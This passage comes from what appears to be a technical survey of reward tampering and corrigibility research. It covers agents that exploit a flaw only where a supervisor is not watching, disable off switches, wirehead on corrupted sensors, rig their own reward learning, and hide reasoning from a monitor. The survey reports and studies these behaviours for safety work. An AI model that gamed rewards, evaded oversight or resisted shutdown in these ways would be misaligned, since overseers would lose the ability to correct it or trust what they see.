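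Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small problem about oversight. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in it earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. The environment reverses the agent's first choice 10% of the time. Another test had an off switch that the agent could disable, and a third had a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random.

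| Algorithm | What it learns in the oversight test | Average reward in that test | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Choose reality and exploit the flaw everywhere | −2.6 | Leaves it on | Drinks it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation and exploit the flaw everywhere | 0.6 | Disables it | Avoids it |
| Evolution strategies | Choose reality and exploit the flaw only there | 2.7 | Disables it | Avoids it |

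The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% reversal. An agent that always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well only in the simulation, where the supervisor is looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. None of the algorithms both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky.

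Everitt and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore time-inconsistency and that some versions of Sarsa may naturally plan for it. The analogy is reasonable, but the experiments changed the agents' actions, not their reward functions. The proofs also apply only to algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Neural networks share parameters between states, so the results may not apply to them.

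### Attempts with neural networks

An agent needs access to a copy of its current reward function to apply it to a predicted future. Most deep reinforcement learning agents lack this access and only receive a number after each action. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) has the agent train a network to predict its reward, which serves as its current reward function. They write that earlier work on the idea never tested it in practice.

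The method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values. An experience consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent learns from the experience as usual. Otherwise, the agent trains two copies of itself for a few thousand steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with its current reward model and value estimates. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

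Suppose a robot arm discovers a button that gives it 50 points. A copy that learned from this discovery would hold the button down instead of reaching for its target. The current reward model predicts no points for the button, so this copy gets a low score and the agent discards the experience.

The copies must train long enough for their behaviour to change. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies before and after a single training step, the method did not reliably prevent tampering. The agent's behaviour changed only once its value estimates were higher for the new behaviour, and by then its reward model also scored that behaviour higher.

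They tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Some tasks allowed tampering. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raised the observed reward for each rock to 10, and the robot arm had its hidden button. Other tasks had ordinary flaws in the reward, such as a forbidden shortcut that was penalized only when a supervisor was present. Agents without the check exploited these opportunities, while agents with it performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward.

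Opryshko and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which did nearly as well. They trained a reward model on the initial data, froze it, and let the agent learn from the model's predictions with no further checks. The method matched training on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds and the arm with the button. It failed in the task with the forbidden shortcut, where nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the intended reward. It also failed in Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, but the full method succeeded there only because they gave it a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect. The forbidden-shortcut task is therefore the only one that clearly shows the benefit of checking each experience, and it doesn't involve tampering.

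Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent scores each copy's policy to within ε of its true performance, it always rejects an experience that would lower performance by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Suppose ε is 1 and a policy's true performance would fall from 10 to 7. The old policy scores at least 9 and the new one at most 8, so the agent rejects the experience. If performance would fall only from 10 to 9, the scores could come out in the wrong order. The guarantee is of little use if the reward model is badly wrong about the tampering policy, which the proof does not rule out.

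In practice, the accuracy depends on initial data that contains no tampering. For the grid worlds, the experimenters collected this data in versions that offered no opportunity to cheat. For the robots, random movements were enough, since they rarely triggered the exploit. In one grid world, every run succeeded after 300 steps of initial training, but without any initial training the method did no better than ordinary learning. Small differences from the initial data could also make detection less reliable. This happened when the number of supervisors on the screen was raised from one to ten, a purely visual change.

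The method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training on the robot tasks. It also had to predict where each copy's actions would lead. A learned model worked well for this in one test, but the other tests used the simulator's own rules, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial reward model could entrench bad preferences, since the agent uses that model to decide what to learn from. If the initial data had rewarded collecting rocks, a user's first rewards for diamonds would look like a surprising source of points. A copy of the agent that learned from those rewards would collect diamonds, which the current reward model would score low, so the agent would discard the correction.

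## Reward learning that the agent cannot steer

Agents that judge the future by their current reward function either resist correction or have no reason to seek it. Designers could instead build an agent that is unsure of its reward function and learns it from people while it works. This agent has a reason to seek correction, because it learns what to maximise from corrections. But if its actions affect what people tell it, it can steer the learning towards a function that is easy to satisfy, as Dewey's value learner can.

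*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The answer of the first parent she asks determines her reward function. Success comes more easily in banking, so she would get a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's. Suppose she knows that her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". If she maximises her expected reward, she will ask her mother, which teaches her nothing new but gives her the banker's reward function.

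### When an agent can rig its own learning

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. Let h be the complete history of actions and observations. Each candidate reward function R assigns a number to h. A learning process ρ is a rule that gives the probability of each candidate once the history is complete. The value of a policy π is

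V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h, ρ) × R(h), summed over h and R.

The policy therefore influences both what happens and which function scores it.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. Whatever has happened so far, the sum

Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h, ρ) × R

must be the same for every policy. This is a weighted average of the functions themselves, not of the scores they give.

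A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, which the agent can learn about but not choose. There must be a fixed rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | h), summed over μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the agent's actions may change how much it learns about the environment, but its expected later beliefs always equal its present ones.

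Whether the child's learning process meets these conditions depends on what she believes about her parents.

| What the child believes beforehand | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | No | No |

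If the answers are independent, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child can't shift the average. But suppose her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". Asking her mother would make her certain of banking and asking her father would make her certain of medicine, yet no fixed fact about her environment could make both conclusions correct.

An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it plays. Each function has a probability of 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by swapping, because it then gets its reward for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

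Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments always is. The counterpart gives the same average reward function after every history, but the individual functions can be strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, an environment where both would say "banker" gets the function

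1.5 × (banker's reward) − 0.5 × (doctor's reward),

and one where they disagree gets half of each. If her mother says "banker", these two environments are equally likely and average out to the ordinary banker's reward. The theorem covers the chess agent too, so some uninfluenceable process would also lead it to lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from steering what it learns, but designers still have to make sure that it learns from the right facts.

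A riggable process can make the agent choose a policy that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother, whichever career she ends up with. Asking her mother then scores 9 under the banker's function and 0 under the doctor's, while asking her father scores 10 and 1. Asking her father is better under both functions, but she still asks her mother, because she compares the 9 she would get as a banker with the 1 she would get as a doctor.

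Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if the best policy would sacrifice reward with certainty under some relabelling of the candidate functions. A relabelling replaces each function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. Since the theorem only requires this behaviour under some relabelling, a particular agent with a riggable process may never show it.

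### Making the reward function a fact

In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and uses people's instructions, ratings or choices as evidence about it. One version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In this setup, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward function, which the robot has to infer from what the person does.

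Everitt and colleagues analyse direct learning with a causal influence diagram. Let D₂ be the data that the user provides after the agent's first action. These data can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions:

A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The agent's only reason to influence the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This holds if the data don't directly affect the world or the reward and carry no information about how the world will behave.

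In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user tile as soon as possible, learns there that the user wants diamonds, and then collects them. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of instructions, the agent would not learn from it.

In the other, counterfactual construction, the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope during the next hour can write its own. If it instead has to maximise what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing a note itself, because that note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

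Formally, if s is the safe policy, the probability of each reward function in an environment μ is

P(R | μ, η) = Σ P(h | s, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), summed over h.

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For the rocks-and-diamonds world, Everitt and colleagues choose a safe policy that goes to the user and stays there. They assume the agent has already explored enough to learn how the user updates the reward function. The agent can then predict that the safe policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

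Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one in a small grid based on the career example. Reaching money earns 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and every step subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each function half the weight. Under the safe policy, the agent goes straight to the mother, so the experimenters treated her answer as correct when scoring both agents.

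| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual learner's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
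| Either answer, but the same one | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the ordinary learner knows how the parents would disagree, it still makes a detour to hear an answer it could predict. When both would say "doctor", it avoids asking, because either parent's answer would lower the reward it expects. The result for independent answers is weaker evidence against the ordinary learner, since it does badly there only because the experimenters chose the mother's answer as the correct one, when they could as easily have chosen the father's.

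### Where learning still goes wrong

A direct learner needs a likelihood, the probability of each piece of user data under each possible intention. It can't estimate this from experience because it never observes the intended reward function, so its designers must supply it. Suppose the agent in the grid world thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the user says "diamonds". If the designers assumed that users state their goal correctly 90% of the time, the agent becomes 90% confident that the user wants diamonds. If they assumed that users answer at random, it stays at 50%, even when the user is telling the truth.

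Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people act roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption may not hold for data that the agent has corrupted, or for the actions of people who are still learning. A chess beginner who blunders away her queen might appear to want to lose it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem with a predictor that tries to infer someone's goal by watching her improve. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

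Designers could also try to make people's choices fit the likelihood. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared short segments of behaviour while seeing the statistic that the assumed preference model uses to score each segment. This might make the likelihood more accurate. But if a display can change people's stated preferences, an agent that controls what people see may be able to change those preferences too.

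Even with an accurate likelihood, the agent may gather information in harmful ways. Suppose two careers are equally likely to be the right one, and choosing the right one gives a reward of 10 while the wrong one gives 0. Knowing the answer raises the expected reward from 5 to 10, so the agent would give up any amount of reward less than 5 to learn it. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. It would hold back only if the candidate reward functions penalized the harm enough.

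Designers don't have to give the counterfactual learner a likelihood, because it can learn how users update reward functions by watching them. This works only if users would follow the same stable rules in the counterfactual world as in the actual one. Everitt and colleagues also note that both constructions can require a lot of computation. A counterfactual learner may also ignore a real correction that would not have happened under the safe policy. For example, suppose a robot breaks a vase and its owner tells it to be more careful. If the safe policy is to stay on the charging dock, the robot may ignore the instruction, because the owner would not have given it under that policy.

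To guard against such failures, Everitt and colleagues suggest building the agent to ignore possible changes to its learning process when it plans. This lets the user replace that process with one that returns the current reward function.

Both constructions also assume that there is a definite reward function to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question this assumption because people's preferences change, sometimes under the agent's influence. They imagine Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first conspiracy theory it shows him scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will convert him if the interaction lasts more than two steps.

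A system that always uses Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories, it would keep showing them to him, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for such cases and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be useful. An agent could learn Bob's initial preferences by an uninfluenceable process, but someone would still have to decide that those are the preferences that count.

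Language models trained on human preferences show a different limit. People compare responses that the language model itself wrote, so its behaviour affects what the reward model learns. *Alignment Tampering* describes an experiment with a language model trained so that its better answers tended to include the word "AI". GPT-4.1 stood in for human judges and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The reward model learned to favour the word, and further training raised the share of answers containing it from 19.4% to 100%.

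The experimenters then tried four reward models that the language model had not influenced. All four preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. Yet when the experimenters sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the word still became more common, because the language model's good answers tended to contain it, so protecting the reward function from influence did not remove the bias. The experimenters had deliberately linked the word to quality and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

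### Indifference methods

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance. Indifference methods instead adjust the agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event, such as a person changing its reward function.

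Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot at a concert. It gives wristbands to visitors who seem old enough to drink, and later earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half the visitors are old enough, and two-thirds of visitors look their age. A human checks 1% of visitors, corrects any mistake and deducts a point for it. The robot averages about 0.50 points per visitor if it assigns wristbands by appearance and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

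One remedy is to use the counterfactual construction and reward the robot for serving a drink based on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. That depends only on the visitor's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands.

The designers could also count the robot's reward only for visitors whom a human checks. Let Z be the event that no human checks a visitor, and let c be the constant reward the robot gets in that case. The value of a policy is then

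P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × (expected reward if Z does not happen).

The robot can't change P(Z), so only the expected reward in the last term depends on its policy. It behaves as if a human will check every visitor, even though this happens only 1% of the time.

A further method lets people switch an agent from one reward function, R, to another, R′. At the switch, the agent receives a correction like the one that made Holtman's factory agent indifferent to the button press:

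C = (best expected reward under R) − (expected reward under R′).

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would lose nothing by deleting this term, and suggest multiplying the subtracted part by slightly less than 1 to make it more stable.

Designers can use these methods without fully understanding the agent's reward function, whereas designers of a direct learner have to model it. But an indifferent agent has no reason to report a broken off switch. A direct learner might report it because it values people's corrections as information.

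*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) goes beyond indifference by giving the agent a small reward for accepting updates. It first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. It then rewards each action with the long-term value the action would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if the agent actually accepts them.

Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it goes straight to its target and refuses to shut down, 8 if it first detours to disable the shutdown signal, and 5 if it goes straight and accepts shutdown. Under Hudson's rule, going straight is worth 10 if the robot refuses shutdown and 10 + δ if it accepts. The detour is worth at most 8 + δ, so the robot goes straight and accepts shutdown.

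This works only if the agent considers just the reward for its present action, and if blocking updates, such as by disabling the signal, always reduces that reward. Hudson found that the method made agents accept updates in grid worlds. A version that changed only the prompts also made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.

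## Learning when the observed reward may be false

Indifference methods and counterfactual learning aim to remove an agent's reason to corrupt its feedback, but an agent can also receive false rewards without trying to. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it steps into the shower, so that it observes the maximum reward. Even a robot whose only goal was the intended task would have to work out whether to believe this reward.

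They model the problem as a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Like an ordinary decision process, it has a finite set of states and actions. A true reward function gives the intended reward for each state s, between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

C_s returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward unchanged where the sensor works. The agent knows neither C_s nor the true reward function and sees only the output of C_s. Kumar and colleagues later drew on this model for their corrupt feedback process.

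Random noise in a reward is easier to deal with than a consistently false reward, because noise averages out over many visits. The shower gives a reward of 1 every time, so the robot learns nothing by going back. The model represents only the difference between the true and observed rewards, not its cause. Its results therefore apply both to tampering and to badly written reward functions, such as the one that let the boat-racing program score well by going in circles.

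Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent misses because it doesn't know which world it is in:

regret after t steps = (expected true reward of the best policy for this world) − (expected true reward of the agent's policy).

An agent's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world it might face.

### A world and its mirror image

Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

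The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If the true reward in a state is x, the mirror world has a true reward of 1 − x there. Its corruption function first reverses the true reward and then applies the original corruption. The two reversals cancel:

C_s(1 − (1 − x)) = C_s(x).

The agent therefore observes exactly the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.

Suppose the robot can either bake cakes or stand in the shower:

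| | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first world, the shower's reward is false. In the mirror world, it is genuine and the reward for cakes is inflated. Over 100 steps, a robot that always stands in the shower has a regret of 80 in the first world and 0 in the mirror world. These figures are reversed for a robot that always bakes. A robot that divides its time equally between the two has a regret of 40 in each world, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

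The general argument has the same form. Let M and m be the largest and smallest amounts of true reward that any policy can collect in a world over t steps. If the agent collects G, its regret is M − G. In the mirror world the agent collects t − G and the best policy collects t − m, so the agent's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, the theorem follows by choosing the world where M − m is largest.

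Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not surprising. If every kind of corruption is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. Designers have to assume some connection before an agent can learn anything from its rewards.

### When only a few rewards are false

Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states have corrupt rewards. Some states may be known to be safe, such as those in the laboratory where the designers built the robot, and at most q of the other states are corrupt. They reject the assumption that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, because the robot in the shower observes the maximum reward when the true reward may be 0.

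They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state it likes. High rewards must also be common, in the sense that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of the risky states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. They concede that real agents usually can't stay wherever they like. But assuming an easy environment makes their next result stronger, because it shows that agents can fail even when the task is easy.

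The result concerns two Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for each possible world and update these probabilities from experience. One maximises the reward it expects to observe. The other maximises the true reward it expects, and uses observed rewards only as evidence. There are sets of worlds that satisfy all the assumptions in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step that approaches

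1 − 1/(number of risky states).

The first agent fails because it goes wherever the observed reward is highest, including the shower. The second agent would avoid the shower if it could detect that the reward there was false, but it can't.

Suppose there are ten rooms, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the second agent settles in the room its beliefs favour, say the tenth. But the same observations could come from a world where the tenth room's true reward is 0.1 and the first room's is 1, so that only those two rooms are corrupt. In that world the agent still stays in the tenth room and gets 0.9 less than it could at every step. However long it stays, it never observes anything that distinguishes the two worlds.

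This is a worst case, and the agent may have good reason to consider such a world unlikely. By its own beliefs, no other policy would earn more true reward on average. The proof also requires the agent to have a single favourite room after exploring, so it might not apply to an agent with very uniform beliefs. But the result shows that treating reward as evidence is not enough protection. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning likewise depended on a signal that is uncorrupted by default.

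### Hearing about the shower from the kitchen

A standard reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only when it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every reward the robot observes for showering is corrupt. The robot could avoid this by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. At each step, the agent receives a report about a randomly chosen state, which may differ from its current one. Some states may not be observable from where the agent is.

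They assume that the accuracy of a report depends on where the agent receives it, not on which state it concerns. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor. A robot in the shower may receive false reports about every room, while in the kitchen it receives true ones about all of them, including the shower.

Suppose there are two rooms, each worth either 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts reports. If a robot gets reports in both rooms that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the reports must be true, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt. An ordinary learner gets a report only about the room it is in. If the report is 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, the learner can rule out only that the first is worth 1 and the second 0, since both reports would then be false, and three possibilities remain.

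In general, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three are correct and a majority vote gives the right answer. A thousand observations from within the shower count as only one, because they all pass through the same corruption. Under these conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward also falls towards zero.

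The proof guarantees that the agent learns the rewards in a finite time, but that time could be very long. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has received reward information about every state from every place it needs to visit. For ten states and four actions, where the best route between any two states takes at most five steps on average, the bound is about 21 billion steps, though an agent that explored more sensibly would need fewer.

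Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare four ways of learning a reward function, two of which this report has not yet discussed. One is learning from stories, which Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed in 2016 as a way agents could learn human values. The other is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In one version, a supervisor occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation.

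| Method | States the agent can learn about | Can it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Only the present one | Only if there is no corruption |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Those within a few steps of the present one | Sometimes |
| Learning from stories | Any that a story can describe | Yes, if the agent hears stories in enough places |
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | Any that the supervisor evaluates | Yes, if the agent can hear the evaluations somewhere safe |

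Researchers had disagreed about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's reward function from her actions. Some thought the robot would have no incentive to corrupt its observations, since it treats them only as evidence. Others thought it was as vulnerable as any reward maximiser. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two rooms, where the robot can learn about the person's preferences only in the second. In that room, it always sees her take the action that favours staying. This could mean that she prefers the second room, or that she prefers the first and the robot is misperceiving her.

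The robot can't tell from what happens next, because it doesn't know how reliably her actions work. If it considers misperception less likely, it stays in the second room permanently. If she actually prefers the first room, its regret is as large as possible. This example is more contrived than the shower example, so Everitt and colleagues think these robots may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners.

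A majority vote gives the wrong answer if most of the reports share an error. Stories may be biased in the same way wherever the robot hears them, and a supervisor may misjudge the same situation every time. Everitt and colleagues say that handling such errors requires different assumptions from handling faulty sensors.

The vote also requires that the corruption not follow the agent from state to state. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, the fake diamonds are pictures on the agent's camera lens, so they stay in view wherever it goes. A modeller could treat each position with a picture on the lens as a separate corrupt state, but q might then be too large for the vote to work. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can change the corruption function, for example by building a delusion box around itself. Kumar and colleagues' model lets an agent ask about actions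 it isn't taking, and later algorithms use this kind of decoupling in policy-gradient learning and Q-learning.

### Choosing at random among the good options

Many agents have no feedback except their own observed reward, but they can still reduce the damage by not insisting on the highest observed reward. Jessica Taylor proposed such agents, called quantilisers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her paper with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be fine, whereas someone who searched the heap for the highest-scoring apple might end up choosing among only bad ones.

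In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In an easy environment, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states should qualify, and at most q of them are corrupt. If there are N states in total, the agent's average true reward per step is therefore at least

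δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

A high δ means better rewards but fewer honest states to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

Suppose 2 states out of 2,000 are corrupt. Then δ is about 0.968 and at least 63 states qualify. The agent has about a 3% chance of picking a corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. With 2,000 risky states, the Bayesian agents' worst-case regret can be as high as 0.9995.

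Randomness helps because a maximiser seeks out the states where corruption has inflated the reward. If the corrupt states were scattered by chance, randomness would make no difference. The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one of a hundred actions leads to an uncorrupted state worth slightly less than 1, and the rest lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. A learner that sometimes acts at random almost always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser that picks at random between the two states has an even chance of choosing the uncorrupted one.

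Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. One comparison agent, softmax Q-learning, chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

| Agent | Average true reward, one goal | Two goals | Four goals |
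|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

An even choice among the goal tiles and the corrupt one would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The quantilisers come fairly close to this with two or four goals, but with one goal, two of them do much worse than the agent's definition implies. The averages also hide large differences between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. With four goals, this should happen in about one run in five. That rate might be acceptable for a robot in a shower, but not for an agent that could do lasting harm once it controlled its reward.

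Most agents can't earn much by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also define a quantiliser that chooses among policies. The policies must earn their rewards in different states, because otherwise the agent might choose at random among many routes to the same corrupt state. This version has to evaluate every fixed policy, so they offer it only as theory. They suggest that quantilisers may be less likely to wirehead, since overriding a sensor may take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. This argument depends on honest options outnumbering corrupt ones, so it is plausible for a clumsy robot but less so for an agent that knows many ways to tamper.

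Taylor's original version uses a base distribution over actions, such as what human demonstrators do, instead of counting states. It samples from the top fraction f of that distribution, as ranked by the agent's utility function. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that such an agent takes any action at most 1/f times as often as the demonstrators. With f = 0.1, an action they take once in 10,000 attempts has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and an action they never take has a probability of zero. But this limit applies to a single choice, and tampering may well take several steps. Over ten such choices with f = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

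Carey shows that quantilisation gives the best guarantee when there is a limit on how far the measured reward can fall below the true reward. Without that limit, imitating the demonstrators gives the best guarantee. The condition suits wireheading because wireheading inflates the measured reward, and the condition does not restrict inflation.

He tested the method on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, all with flawed rewards but no tampering. Quantilisers beat reinforcement learning on the true score in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, so the abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is too strong.

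### Rewards that stand out from their neighbours

An agent may also be able to spot a false reward by comparing it with rewards in similar states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, so the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, which the designers supply. It also assumes that observed rewards break this limit more badly in corrupt states than in uncorrupted ones.

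Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule. It marks the worst as corrupt, then the next worst, and stops when the next state no longer conflicts with any unmarked one. The agent then replaces each marked reward with the lowest value that the remaining states allow. In one of their grids, a corner has an observed reward of 11 and an adjacent tile has 7. Neighbouring rewards may differ by at most 1, so the corner is marked as corrupt. The adjacent 7 implies that the corner is worth at least 6, so the agent assigns it 6, which is its true reward.

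An agent that learned from the observed rewards in this grid went straight to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48. With detection, it earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, but it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the method finds an optimal policy if at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. The method also worked in a second grid where the best route had to pass through a corrupt state.

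Corruption that affects most states equally would be much harder to detect. After an agent pushes the base block in Kumar and colleagues' simulated room, every later reading is wrong by the same amount, so the later readings still agree with one another. If there were enough of these inaccurate readings, the few accurate ones from before the push could look like the false ones.

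## Decoupled approval

In Kumar and colleagues' simulated room, pushing the base block does not change the differences between later readings, so an agent that learned only from those differences would still learn the right thing. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces two learning algorithms that work this way.

Both use approval feedback, in which a supervisor rates an action by its immediate and long-term consequences. A cleaning robot might get a high rating for opening a cupboard because the mop is inside. Since the rating already covers the future, the agent sets the discount factor to 0 and takes the action with the highest expected approval, without adding up later ratings. The theory requires only that the supervisor give better actions higher ratings.

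Approval alone doesn't stop tampering, because an ordinary learner gets ratings only for actions it has just taken, and those actions may have corrupted the ratings. The supervisor could rate each action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait for a rating at every step.

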